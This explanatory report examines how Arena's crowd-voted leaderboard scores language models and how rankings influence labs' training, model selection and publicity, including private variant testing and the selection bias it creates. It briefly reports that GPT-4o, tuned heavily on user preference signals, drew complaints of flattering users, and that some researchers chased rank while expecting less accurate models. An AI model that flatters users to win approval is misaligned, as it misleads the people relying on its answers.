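# How Public Leaderboard Rankings Influence AI Labs' Post-Training Decisions

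## How arena rankings turn votes into scores

Arena (arena.ai) is a public website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous AI models, read the answers side by side and vote for the better one. The company that runs the site computes a ranking from the votes. The models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the firms that build them, usually called labs, watch the ranking closely. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) describes the site as the de facto standard for comparing such models, but also criticizes it at length. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, a lab whose own models are in the ranking.

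Arena opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a doctoral research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The research collective LMSys ran it until September 2024, when it moved to its own address, lmarena.ai. LMSys' *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) gave independence as a reason for the move. The project became a company called LMArena in April 2025, as the news site Maginative reported in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*, and took its present name in January 2026. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' account of the method, counted about 240,000 votes by January 2024. By June 2026, the total had passed 82 million, according to Arena's *$100M in eight months*.

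### What a voter does

In each comparison, called a battle, a visitor types any prompt and the platform picks two models to answer it, labeled A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting. The models' names appear only after the vote, and the platform then picks a new pair. Arena also lets visitors choose two named models to compare, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking.

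The classic voting screen has four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed a public log of 1.8 million battles from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters called a tie in 18.7% of them and rejected both answers in 17.0%, so about 64% of votes picked a winner. Each entry records the names of the two models, the vote, the time, the language, the number of turns, the lengths of the prompt and both answers, and a scrambled identifier that Arena derives from the voter's network address.

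Not every vote counts toward the ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since July 2025 the company has removed some votes on very frequently repeated prompts (about 10% of all votes) and has dropped conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its name (less than 4%). In September 2025 it added a filter against users whose votes look arbitrary. Since May 2026 it has also counted votes from battles that begin as ordinary one-model chats, a tenth of which the platform converts partway through. Their prompts are longer, harder and more often about code. Arena estimates and removes two biases in these votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model the user had been talking to.

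### Post-training

A lab makes a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. The pre-trained model knows a great deal but makes a poor assistant, because it can just as easily continue a question with more questions as answer it. The second stage, post-training, is everything the lab does afterwards to shape how the model answers. It usually begins with fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a rater scores them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. When the aim is to please people, the rater is often a reward model, a second model trained on human choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people will prefer.

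Like a battle, each example in a reward model's training data consists of a prompt, two answers and a choice. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the company has offered a ranking since July 2026 that replaces voters with reward models built from millions of its users' preferences.

Rankings can also affect which model a lab releases, an influence that is easy to overlook because choosing a model involves no training. Singh and colleagues observe that a lab typically ends development with several finished candidates, which differ in post-training method or settings, do well on different tasks and perform about equally overall. A clear lead on an arena-style ranking can tip the choice between them. So a ranking could influence the released model through the examples, the reward model or this final selection, and in the last case the lab need not have trained any candidate with the ranking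 in mind. LMArena, an interested party, has told its users that their votes have "already changed how models are trained" and which ones get released.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the Arena score

One could rank models by the share of battles they win. The trouble is that a model which happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for recovering strengths from paired comparisons. It gives each model one number, its strength, and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between the two strengths. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

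P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal strengths give one half. As a pulls ahead of b the probability climbs towards one, without ever getting there.

Nobody can observe the models' strengths directly, so the fitting program estimates them from the votes. For any proposed set of strengths, the formula assigns a probability to every result in the log. The program searches for the set that makes the recorded results, taken together, most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate). Chiang and colleagues let a result take any value between 0 and 1, so a tie can count as something between a loss and a win. They also weight each battle inversely to the probability that the platform would draw that pair, so that pairings it shows often do not dominate the fit.

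The formula depends only on differences between strengths, so adding the same amount to every strength leaves the probabilities unchanged. Arena can therefore choose a convenient scale, and it uses the one familiar from chess Elo ratings. The Arena score is the strength multiplied by 400/ln 10, or about 174, plus a constant. On this scale, a lead of D points means odds of 10^(D/400) to 1, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The site once computed true Elo scores, which change a little after every result, and journalists still call the current scores "Elo". *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) points out that a running score like Elo never settles, while a fit to the whole log of votes converges on the true value where there is one. Convergence is clearly better for scoring a model that does not change.

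The figures below, from the ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, show how the scale works. They come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the standings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, and cover the general text board, one of several Arena boards.

| Place | Model | Lab | Arena score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1527 ±10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1520 ±5 | 27,193 |
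| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1513 ±9 | 5,555 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1511 ±6 | 16,158 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1506 ±6 | 18,286 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1504 ±4 | 45,315 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1503 ±9 | 5,216 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1503 ±3 | 84,188 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1503 ±5 | 22,408 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 1501 ±4 | 64,074 |
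| 22 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 1488 ±4 | 44,364 |

Gemini 4 Carbon, in the first row, leads Kimi K3, in the last, by 39 points. That lead gives it odds of 10^(39/400), or about 1.25 to 1, which is an expected win rate of 1.25/2.25, or about 56%. Twenty-one places on the list therefore amount to about six more wins per hundred than in an even match. The first-place model leads the second by 7 points, which gives it an expected win rate of 51%. Margins on this board were already small in March 2026, when *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) noted that the first-place model beat the twentieth-place model only 58% of the time.

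These scores are relative, so they don't measure whether voters found the answers good enough. Chen and colleagues found that between May 2023 and August 2024 the average score of the models in battle rose by 245 points, so that a typical late model would be expected to score about 78% against a typical early one. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of battles at the start and 20.6% at the end. On pairs of models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decided votes stayed flat. Voters had become harder to satisfy, but this barely affected the ranking because it depends on comparisons.

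A model's rank can also change when the model stays the same and its score barely changes. An earlier *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from IT之家 ranked Claude Fable 5 first in early September 2026, with a score of 1507. By late November it ranked sixth, although its score had fallen only to 1504, a change well within the margin of error.

### Why neighbours are often tied

The figure after each ± marks a confidence interval. The example LMArena published with its ranking code uses a 95% level, which means that if the voting were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true score. The intervals shrink roughly with the square root of the number of votes, which is why Claude Opus 4.6 has ±3 with over 84,000 votes and the leader has ±10 with about 4,000.

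The top models are hard to rank because closely matched models need more battles to separate than they usually get. Showing at the 95% confidence level that one model beats another 51% of the time, rather than exactly half, takes about 9,600 decided battles between them. Hays and colleagues report that a pair on Arena usually has tens to hundreds. The Bradley-Terry fit is more precise than this comparison suggests because it also uses each model's results against all the others, but those results don't fully make up for the shortage.

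Arena has dealt with the resulting ties in two ways. Under the method in Chiang and colleagues' paper, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own, so several models could share first place. Since November 2025, Arena has given each model its own place, in order of score, and listed beside it a "rank spread" from the best to the worst place that the intervals allow. The best place is calculated in the same way as the earlier rank. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper end lies above this model's lower end.

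Based on the rounded figures in the table, Gemini 4 Carbon could rank anywhere from first to third. Gemini 4 Neon, listed third, could be first, or tenth or lower. Claude Opus 4.6 has by far the most votes, but its spread of possible ranks still runs from third to tenth or lower. Arena adds that two models are tied if their spreads overlap, which seems too generous. Carbon and Opus 4.6 overlap at third place, even though the lower end of Carbon's score interval is 11 points above the upper end of Opus 4.6's. Comparing the score intervals is safer. The change of display also affected competition among labs, because there is now always exactly one model in first place, even when the evidence for its position is weak.

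### What the method takes for granted

The intervals account only for the sampling error that comes from having a finite number of votes. The scores also depend on assumptions about how the votes came in, and Singh and colleagues single out three of them.

Arena rankings assume unbiased sampling, meaning that the battles behind a model's score fairly represent its performance. Arena's weighting corrects for the platform showing some pairs of models more often than others. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's current policy, maintains that scores stay unbiased however the company sets the sampling. That may well be true of how pairs are drawn, but it does not prevent bias when a lab has several versions scored and publishes the one with the luckiest score.

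The method also assumes transitivity, because each model gets only one score. If A tends to beat B, and B tends to beat C, then A must tend to beat C, even if A and C have never been compared. But a model's relative strength can vary by topic. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had an AI judge compare GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with Llama 2, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python and 53.3% on film recommendations. A single score averages over such differences, and the average depends on what people asked. Chiang and colleagues' confidence intervals remain valid in large samples even where the Bradley-Terry formula is only an approximation, but the score is then the best one-number summary for a particular mix of prompts and voters.

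Finally, every model must connect to every other through some chain of battles. If two groups of models never met, the models could be ranked within each group but not across groups. New models on Arena constantly battle old ones, so this condition is generally easy to satisfy, though Singh and colleagues argue that retiring many models weakens the links.

### Who votes, and on what

The score depends on the mix of voters. The *FAQ* lists enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but doesn't give their shares. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, and they warned that prompts typed into a chat page may differ from what people ask in specialised work. Chen and colleagues counted 491,867 voter identifiers in their log. Each identifier stands for a network address, so it may cover a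 household or an office. The most active 1% cast 22% of the votes on the pairs the researchers studied, but leaving those voters out hardly changed the trend they were investigating.

In the early data, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, with no other language above 2%. The conversations were short, averaging 1.3 turns, with prompts of about 95 tokens, or perhaps 70 words. Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic into 600 clusters, including poetry, programming, mathematics and medical questions, and the largest held only 1% of the total. Difficulty is less evenly spread than topic. In November 2025, Arena classified about a third of prompts as hard and 5.5% as expert-level.

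To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students to rejudge 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, and one of two weaker models. The students judged blind, could use a search engine, and took three to five minutes per battle. They agreed with the original voter in 73% to 83% of cases and with one another in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues regard this as a validation, and it is a respectable result for unpaid strangers. They attribute most of the disagreement with the original votes to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Against the weaker opponent, Llama 2 13B, the crowd gave GPT-4 Turbo 81% of the wins, while the two students gave it 89% and 87%. On the Arena scale, those win rates would correspond to leads of roughly 250 points for the crowd and 330 to 370 for the students. The sample is small, but the difference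 is in the direction one would expect if checking facts favours the better model.

The more traditional way to compare models is a fixed test set such as MMLU, a list of multiple-choice questions with an answer key. Such a test is cheap to run, anyone can repeat it, and a model's score does not depend on its rivals. But the questions can leak into the training data, after which the score partly measures memory, and an answer key is of little use for a request to rewrite a difficult letter. Arena's prompts are fresh and open-ended, and the person who wanted the answer judges it. Without an answer key, however, a vote records only a preference, which may not match the facts, and Chiang and colleagues say their method assesses helpfulness and overlooks safety. A lab also cannot reproduce the measurement without the public or a good imitation of it.

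### What a high rank brings

Publicity is the easiest benefit to document. When OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT in 2025, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison noted that it had just taken second place on the board, "so this really is an update worth knowing about". IT之家 reports the standings weekly, and its headline for 23 November announced that Gemini 4 Neon had entered in third place. The article warns that differences within the margin of error count as ties, but the headline omits the spread, which reaches from first place to tenth or beyond.

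Evidence that the rankings influence customers and investors is thinner. Hays and colleagues write that consumers, investors and technology companies all treat arena rankings as a credible and economically relevant signal of quality, citing one reference for each group. This is plausible because a business choosing among dozens of models has few other comparisons that are public, current and free, and IT之家's tables list many models' prices beside their scores. Investors who can't test a lab's models are in a similar position. Singh and colleagues also say that benchmarks in general influence funding decisions. But these claims are about how people regard the rankings, and include no figure for the sales or investment a lab gains by moving from fifth place to first.

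Hays and colleagues assume the motive in their mathematical model and do not estimate such a figure either. In the model, a lab gains something whenever it ranks first on a board that matters to it, whether the board covers all models, only open ones, or only those below a certain price. It gains nothing for coming second. This is a simplification, since second place was enough for Willison. If the assumption is even roughly right, a lab's reward changes abruptly between second and first place, even when the difference for users is very slight, as with the 7 points that separated the top two models at the end of November 2026.

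## What labs have said and done about their rankings

Labs rarely explain their training decisions, so the evidence of how rankings affect post-training comes from a few statements by chief executives, press reports based on internal documents, researchers' remarks to their suppliers, and the timing of releases. This evidence is uneven, and not all of it addresses the same question, because a lab can respond to a ranking in more than one way.

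A lab can change how it trains its models, for instance by giving users' preferences more weight in the reward (a training effect). It can leave training alone and release whichever finished candidate Arena's voters like best (a selection effect). Or it can build and choose its models on other grounds and use the rank only for publicity (a marketing effect), in which case users get the same model they would have had without the ranking.

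An effect on training is the hardest to establish. Labs sell chatbots to the public, so they have their own reasons to train on users' preferences, and a model that pleases a lab's customers will probably please Arena's voters too. A good rank may therefore be a by-product of that training. Showing that the ranking changed the training requires evidence that the lab would have trained differently without Arena.

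### What the heads of Meta and OpenAI have said

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that optimising too much for rankings like Arena's had "led us astray". In the podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, shortly after Meta released its first Llama 4 models in April 2025, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that one of them, Maverick, ranked only 35th on Arena. Zuckerberg replied that such rankings are skewed towards things ordinary people seldom use a chatbot for, and that optimising too much for them had not led to the best product, the most use or the best feedback in Meta AI, the assistant in Meta's apps. He added that his team had found it fairly easy to tune a version of Maverick to rank near the top of Arena. The version Meta released did not have this tuning.

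If Zuckerberg is right, benchmarks affected how Meta trained its models for a time and made those models worse. Meta also used post-training to tune a version of Maverick for Arena's voters, but it released a different version to the public, so for users the work amounted to marketing. Arena confirmed part of this in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted at the time, which described the ranked version as customised to optimise for human preference. Zuckerberg is the only source for the rest. He had an obvious interest in presenting a low ranking as a choice, but little interest in admitting that his company had been wrong to follow benchmarks. He also did not say how much of the misdirected effort had gone into Arena and how much into other tests.

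A few months earlier, Joseph Spisak, a director of product management at Meta, had spoken of the ranking quite differently. "Everyone is striving to be at the top of this leaderboard," he told Miles Kruppa of the Wall Street Journal. *A New Service Ranks AI Systems By Forcing Their Bots To Compete* (Low, 2024) is a repost of Kruppa's article. The remark is good evidence that labs wanted the top rank, but a lab could pursue it by any of the three routes.

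In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, linked training to leaderboard rank in a memo to staff that declared a "code red" over competition from Google. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts the Wall Street Journal's report on the memo, by Sam Schechner and colleagues. Altman told employees to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks and work on ChatGPT. He wrote that the company's first priority was to improve its model through better use of "user signals", and gave an example: "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". User signals are records of what ChatGPT's users like, including their choices between two answers shown side by side.

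This is the closest any lab has come to saying that rankings affect its training. Altman named a source of training data and, in the same sentence, the rank he expected it to bring. But he mentioned the rank in a parenthesis, as an example of success. Google's Gemini 3 had passed OpenAI's models on Arena the month before, and it led the boards for text, web development and vision, according to *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*. OpenAI had larger worries, though, because it was losing market share and Anthropic had edged ahead of it among corporate clients. User signals had raised the number of people who used ChatGPT each day, so Altman might well have asked for more of these signals even if Arena had not existed.

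The memo is also evidence only of what staff were told to do. OpenAI planned to release its next model, GPT-5.2, about a week after the memo, which left almost no time to train it differently. The memo is more likely to have influenced a further model, planned for January with better images, more speed and "a better personality". Other outlets soon repeated the line about Arena, including Futurism in *Sweating AI Bullets*, but Futurism took it from the Journal, so its article isn't independent confirmation.

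### How GPT-4o was made, according to people who worked on it

The same Journal article describes GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. The account comes from anonymous people who took part in the training, so it is weaker evidence than the memo, but it is far more detailed.

ChatGPT showed users two answers to the same question millions of times a day and recorded which one they preferred. OpenAI turned these choices into a training signal and called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". The people who described the method did not explain how it works internally, but reward models are usually trained on choices like these, which have the same form as Arena battles. A chatbot trained this way should do well wherever people compare two answers side by side, including on Arena, which OpenAI does not run. OpenAI also used such comparisons to calculate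 an internal measure called the "win rate". One of the Journal's sources said that the model learns to match users' preferences in these comparisons, after which a lab can "max out the score".

Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on its internal tests of science and reasoning. But when the company put an anonymous version on Arena, it did far better than staff had expected. GPT-4o went to the top of the ranking with record scores, and the approach produced what one person called a "wow" bump in daily use of ChatGPT. Encouraged by this success with users, engineers kept relying on the signals when they post-trained later updates, although some colleagues had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

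Arena plainly played some part in the decision. OpenAI followed the ranking closely, and the new method did surprisingly well there when internal tests gave little reason to prefer it. But the Journal's sources attributed the decision to the model's success with users generally, and staff could also see daily use on their dashboards. A rise in daily use that large might have been enough by itself. The account therefore supports the view that rank was one of two reasons for the training decision, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each mattered.

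OpenAI disputes that user feedback determines how it trains its models. After complaints that GPT-4o flattered users, the company said it had changed its methods to avoid giving user signals too much weight. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balances feedback against expert review and extensive testing. The memo came after that correction, when, according to the Journal, Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst of the problem and could enjoy the benefits.

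Pleasing voters went together with heavier use at OpenAI, while pursuing benchmarks led Meta away from it, because the companies took different approaches. OpenAI trained on its own users' choices and rose on Arena as a result. Meta, by Zuckerberg's account, aimed at the benchmarks and hoped that use would follow. Meta AI's users also differ more from Arena's voters, since most of them use it inside WhatsApp, where, as he remarked, people mostly do not write code.

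### What researchers told a supplier

Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, has described one way commercial pressure for rank reaches the people who do post-training. His company sells human-made training data and evaluations to labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. In *The $1B Al company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini* (Lenny's Podcast, 2025), Chen said that business customers ask a lab's sales staff why they should buy a model that is only fifth on Arena, so the lab has to care about its rank. He also said that researchers have told Surge that climbing the ranking is the only way they will get promoted that year, even though they expect the climb to make the model less accurate and worse at following instructions.

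If this is true, it is an especially troubling training effect, because the people responsible know they are making the model worse. It would also suggest that these researchers would have trained the model differently without Arena, since the reason they gave for the climb was promotion rather than a better model.

But Chen's testimony is secondhand. He did not name a lab or say how many researchers he meant, and "the only way" sounds more like a casual complaint than a promotion policy. He also has a commercial interest. His company, Surge AI, sells careful judgement by experts, the obvious alternative to quick votes by strangers. It also runs a rival leaderboard, Antidote, which it contrasts in its advertising with rankings that favour instantly convincing answers. Chen makes the same contrast in interviews. In Unsupervised Learning's *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are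 Diverging* (2025), he called optimising for Arena "basically optimizing for clickbait".

Chen's story may still be true. As a supplier to most of the leading labs, he hears a good deal of shop talk, and researchers might tell an outsider what they would not tell their managers. His account is the harshest from people close to the labs, but it does not imply that rank governs post-training everywhere. He said some labs work on public benchmarks because their marketing teams need the numbers, while others ignore them and look only at how the model does in real tasks. He praised Anthropic, one of his customers, as principled in this respect.

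### Choosing among finished models

In the same interview, Chen said that labs use evaluations in two ways. They can feed the results back into training, or they can use them at the end to choose which of, say, five candidate checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in training or from different runs) to release. He was speaking of evaluations in general, but labs can use Arena in either way.

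LMArena itself says that Arena serves the second purpose. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it defended tests of unreleased models on the ground that they help labs "identify their best models, and that is a good thing". By December 2024, according to Kruppa's article, xAI, Meta and Google had tested models on the site before releasing them, and Wei-Lin Chiang, one of Arena's founders, said that requests from companies arrived every day. Singh and colleagues later counted 27 private variants from Meta alone in the period before Llama 4.

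There is no documented case in which Arena votes decided which of two candidate models a lab released. The GPT-4o case comes close, since Arena's voters liked a version that the internal tests had not singled out, but the Journal does not report that OpenAI released it for that reason. A lab may also test a model on Arena only to learn how it ranks before announcing it. Selecting models by rank is clearly possible and very probably common, but it is unknown how often this changes which model people get.

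Singh and colleagues also report that labs with more models on Arena, and whose models have appeared in more battles, tend to have a higher best score. Repeated exposure could explain this by helping labs choose or adapt their models. But rich labs may also simply make more and better models, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that capability matters.

### The exchange of November 2024

Observers who think labs chase rankings often cite a week in November 2024 when Google and OpenAI traded first place three times. Google took it again in December.

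| Announced | Model | Lab | Result on Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November | Gemini-Exp-1114 | Google | Shared first place, on more than 6,000 votes |
| 20 November | ChatGPT-4o (2024-11-20) | OpenAI | First place, score 1361, on more than 8,000 votes |
| 21 November | Gemini-Exp-1121 | Google | Tied for first place, 20 points above Exp-1114 |
| 6 December | Gemini-Exp-1206 | Google | First place |

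The releases were too close together for OpenAI and Google to have trained these models in reply to each other. Neowin's *OpenAI releases updated GPT-4o model that reclaims the No.1 spot* (2024) reported that OpenAI's model had been collecting votes for the past week under the name "anonymous-chatbot". It must therefore have joined Arena at about the time Google announced Gemini-Exp-1114, so OpenAI cannot have trained it in reply. TestingCatalog's *Google AI Studio unveils experimental model now ranked 1 on LMArena* (2024) reproduced a post in which Arena announced the rank of Google's second model on 21 November, the day of the model's release. A place in the ranking takes thousands of votes, so the model was almost certainly collecting them before OpenAI made its announcement on 20 November.

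In a few days, the labs could choose when to announce and which of several finished models to put forward. Google could do this easily with experimental models, which a lab can release at short notice without replacing its main product. *Say hello to gemini-exp-1121* (Willison, 2024) notes that the model was available in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, and through Google's API, under a name that was little more than a date. OpenAI's entry, by contrast, went straight into ChatGPT. The exchange is therefore fair evidence that rank affected when the labs released models, and weaker evidence that it affected which models they released.

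This is not evidence that either lab changed its training to rank first that week. The update's focus on writing does fit a longer effort to please voters. OpenAI advertised the new version as a more natural and engaging writer, and its Arena score for creative writing rose from 1365 to 1402, while in mathematics it moved only from fourth place to third. A gain of 37 points means that the new version should win about 55 of every 100 battles against the old one that don't end in a tie. But people who use ChatGPT to write letters also want better prose, so the change would have made sense without a ranking.

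The margins were small. The Decoder's *Google's new experimental Gemini model leads AI rankings* reported that Gemini-Exp-1114 won half of its battles against GPT-4o. The 20 extra points of Gemini-Exp-1114's successor correspond to about three more wins per hundred battles. In two of the three changes that week, Google's model had only drawn level with OpenAI's, but the headlines still reported a new leader.

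Something similar had happened in August, when Google mentioned its lead on Arena in the keynote for its new phones and other devices. A day later, OpenAI went 17 points ahead with a version of GPT-4o, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024). The model had been on the site anonymously for the previous week and had gathered over 11,000 votes, so here too it was ready before the keynote.

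### Rank as publicity

That keynote is one of many cases in which a lab has openly used its ranking to promote itself. After Google drew level again in November 2024, Oriol Vinyals, one of the executives in charge of Gemini, posted the standings on X with three popcorn emojis. A lab can also promote itself with a lower ranking. When a model from the Chinese company 01.AI reached sixth in October 2024, the company's chief executive, Kai-Fu Lee, announced that the model had passed the original GPT-4o. Even sixth place evidently helps a company that wants to be taken seriously alongside much larger rivals.

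xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought the private test into the publicity. According to Unlock-BC, an early version of its Grok 3 had competed on Arena under the name "chocolate", and its success in the blind vote featured prominently in reports of the launch, ahead of xAI's own test results in mathematics, science and coding.

Labs do not always mention their rank, even when it is good. Gemini-Exp-1121 had just tied for first place on Arena when Logan Kilpatrick of Google introduced it. His post, which Willison quotes, described better coding, reasoning and vision but did not mention Arena. Perhaps Kilpatrick was writing for developers, who care more about what a model can do, or perhaps he knew that others would report the ranking. Arena posted the result the same day, and technology sites picked it up. A lab can therefore benefit from a high rank without mentioning it, so omitting the rank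 from a launch post is little evidence that the lab did not want it.

### Labs that steer by other measures

Some evidence points the other way. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta would judge its models mainly by how much people value them in Meta AI, and he cited Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a great model that ranked low. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) noted with some annoyance that the model, which he used every day, ranked 20th in April 2025.

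Claude 3.7 Sonnet's low ranking did not stop developers from buying it. It was the most used model that month on OpenRouter, a service that lets companies switch easily between models from different labs, with 1.21 trillion tokens (the word fragments labs use to measure text). The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed these usage figures as an alternative to Arena, arguing that companies test models on their own work and have a strong incentive to choose well. Willison cautioned that one very large customer could distort the numbers. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a lab cannot sell a model ranked fifth. Chen's sales staff may have been talking to buyers who did not run their own tests.

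More buyers now have such tests. The Information has reported that AI companies are developing internal benchmarks to use in place of public ones. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, measures how models handle long programming tasks across many files. A company that can run tests like this has little use for rankings based on strangers' votes on short conversations.

Labs that compete for such customers need to be good at different things, and the standings differ accordingly. On a Surge AI benchmark that tests whether a model can follow a company's policies through long office tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 52.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 36.6%. On Arena's general text board in November 2026, Argon was 14 points ahead of Opus. The comparison is rough, because Surge ran the two models at different effort settings and has its own interest in such benchmarks. But a lab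 that had trained only to raise one of these scores would probably not have done well on the other.

Post-training methods have changed too. Chen described a move towards reinforcement learning in simulated workplaces, where a model might have to find out why a company's website is down and fix it. The reward depends on a check of the outcome, such as whether the repaired code passes its tests or a certain spreadsheet cell holds the right figure. Since nobody votes on the results, there is no obvious way for a lab's wish to climb Arena to influence this part of training. Chen stressed, however, that the new methods add to training on human preferences rather than replace it.

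This limits how much the change can reduce the influence of rankings. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, in September 2024, more than a year before Altman's memo. Such models did well on hard technical questions but were slower and less helpful with tasks like drafting an email, which is closer to what most people want from ChatGPT. Altman asked for more user signals and a place at the top of Arena for this everyday product.

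## Testing many private variants and reporting the best

A lab can find out what Arena's voters think of several finished models before releasing any of them. It enters them as private variants, which compete under invented names, and can then publish only the one it prefers. In spring 2025, Singh and colleagues argued that this practice inflates the scores of the few labs that use it most. Arena replied that the effect is tiny and soon disappears. Much of the disagreement comes from treating the gain from luck and the gain from real differences between the variants as a single number.

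### How a private test works

Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, describes how labs can test models privately. A lab gives Arena access to an unreleased model. Arena enters the model in battles under an anonymous label, and visitors see only that label, even after they vote. The test runs until the score settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more, or until the lab withdraws the model. Arena then sends the results privately to the lab and removes the model from the site. The public ranking lists only models that the public can use, so the score can appear there if the lab later releases that version but never appears if the lab drops it.

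Arena treats released models more strictly than private variants. Once Arena starts testing a released model, the lab cannot stop the test, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. With a private variant, the lab sees the score before deciding whether it will count.

The policy allows private variants in up to four-fifths of battles, provided that each battle also includes at least one public model. It sets no limit on the number of variants per lab beyond what Arena's system can handle.

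Singh and colleagues acknowledge good reasons for private testing. Visitors can try models still in development, and a lab needs anonymity before a launch. Separately, the lab receives conversations it can train on.

### Who tested how many

Arena does not publish the number of private variants, so Singh and colleagues estimated it with a script. From January to March 2025, the script opened about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in all, and asked both models who they were. It cast only tie votes, and Arena discards conversations that ask models their identity, so the script should not have affected the ranking. Most variants answered readily. Replies from "kronus", "polus" and "rhea" identified them as Llama models made by Meta, while only three replies from Amazon's "raspberry" named its maker.

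On the main board, the researchers found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon, 4 from Cohere, 2 each from OpenAI and Nvidia, and 1 each from Alibaba, Reka, StepFun and xAI. Academic labs had none. The researchers also found none from Anthropic, although they could not identify the owners of 14 other variants. Meta had another 16 variants on the vision board, where people ask about images, for a total of 43. After its 27 tests on the main board, Meta made one model public, and it entered the ranking in second place, according to the conference version of Singh and colleagues' paper.

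A model's reply about its maker is not proof of who made it, since several of Arena's own experimental routers, which pass each prompt to another model, identified themselves as ChatGPT. The three months also included Meta's preparations for Llama 4, so the comparison probably exaggerates Meta's lead over labs that launched at other times. But two of Meta's 27 variants identified themselves to the script only once, which suggests that the script missed others. In its reply, Arena disputes much of the paper but not this count.

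The researchers had an interest in the outcome. Eight of the 13, including the first two and the last listed, work at Cohere, whose newest model, Command A, ranked 19th at the time, according to the business news site The Logic. The Decoder noted that Cohere, a Canadian company, might lose more than most from rules that favour large American firms. Singh and colleagues say their work began when Aya Expanse, an open model Cohere had entered, seemed to get too few battles. When they asked Arena about it in November 2024, they learned that some labs were testing several variants in private.

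Private testing also helps explain how first place changed hands that same month, when Google released two leading models a week apart. Singh and colleagues think a lab is unlikely to manage this without testing several variants at the same time. They also point to 4 March 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 both reached the top of the ranking. Their inference about how many models the labs had ready is reasonable, but it provides little evidence of how much the testing raised the models' scores.

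### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a lab enters two copies of the same model. Both have the same true score, but each measured score also contains an error, because the votes are a finite sample. The errors are as likely to be positive as negative and average zero. Call the two measured scores a and b. The higher one is always

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2,

that is, their average plus half the distance between them. Over many repetitions the average of the two comes out at the true score. The distance is never negative, and it is positive whenever the two scores differ at all. So the higher score is on average too high, even though neither score is biased by itself. This overstatement is selection bias, and the lab need not do anything dishonest to produce it.

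Singh and colleagues prove the same thing for any number of variants. Let F(x) be the probability that a single measured score is x or less. The best of N independent scores is x or less only if all N of them are, which has probability F(x)^N. Wherever F(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1, raising it to the power N makes it smaller, so the best score is less likely than a single score to stay low. The expected excess is the area between the two curves,

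∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx,

and this is positive for any N of two or more, unless the scores do not vary at all.

The size of the excess depends on the standard error, the typical size of the error in one score. For a model that faces equally strong opponents, its estimated Bradley-Terry strength has a standard error of 2/√n after n votes, or about 347/√n points on the Arena scale. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points.

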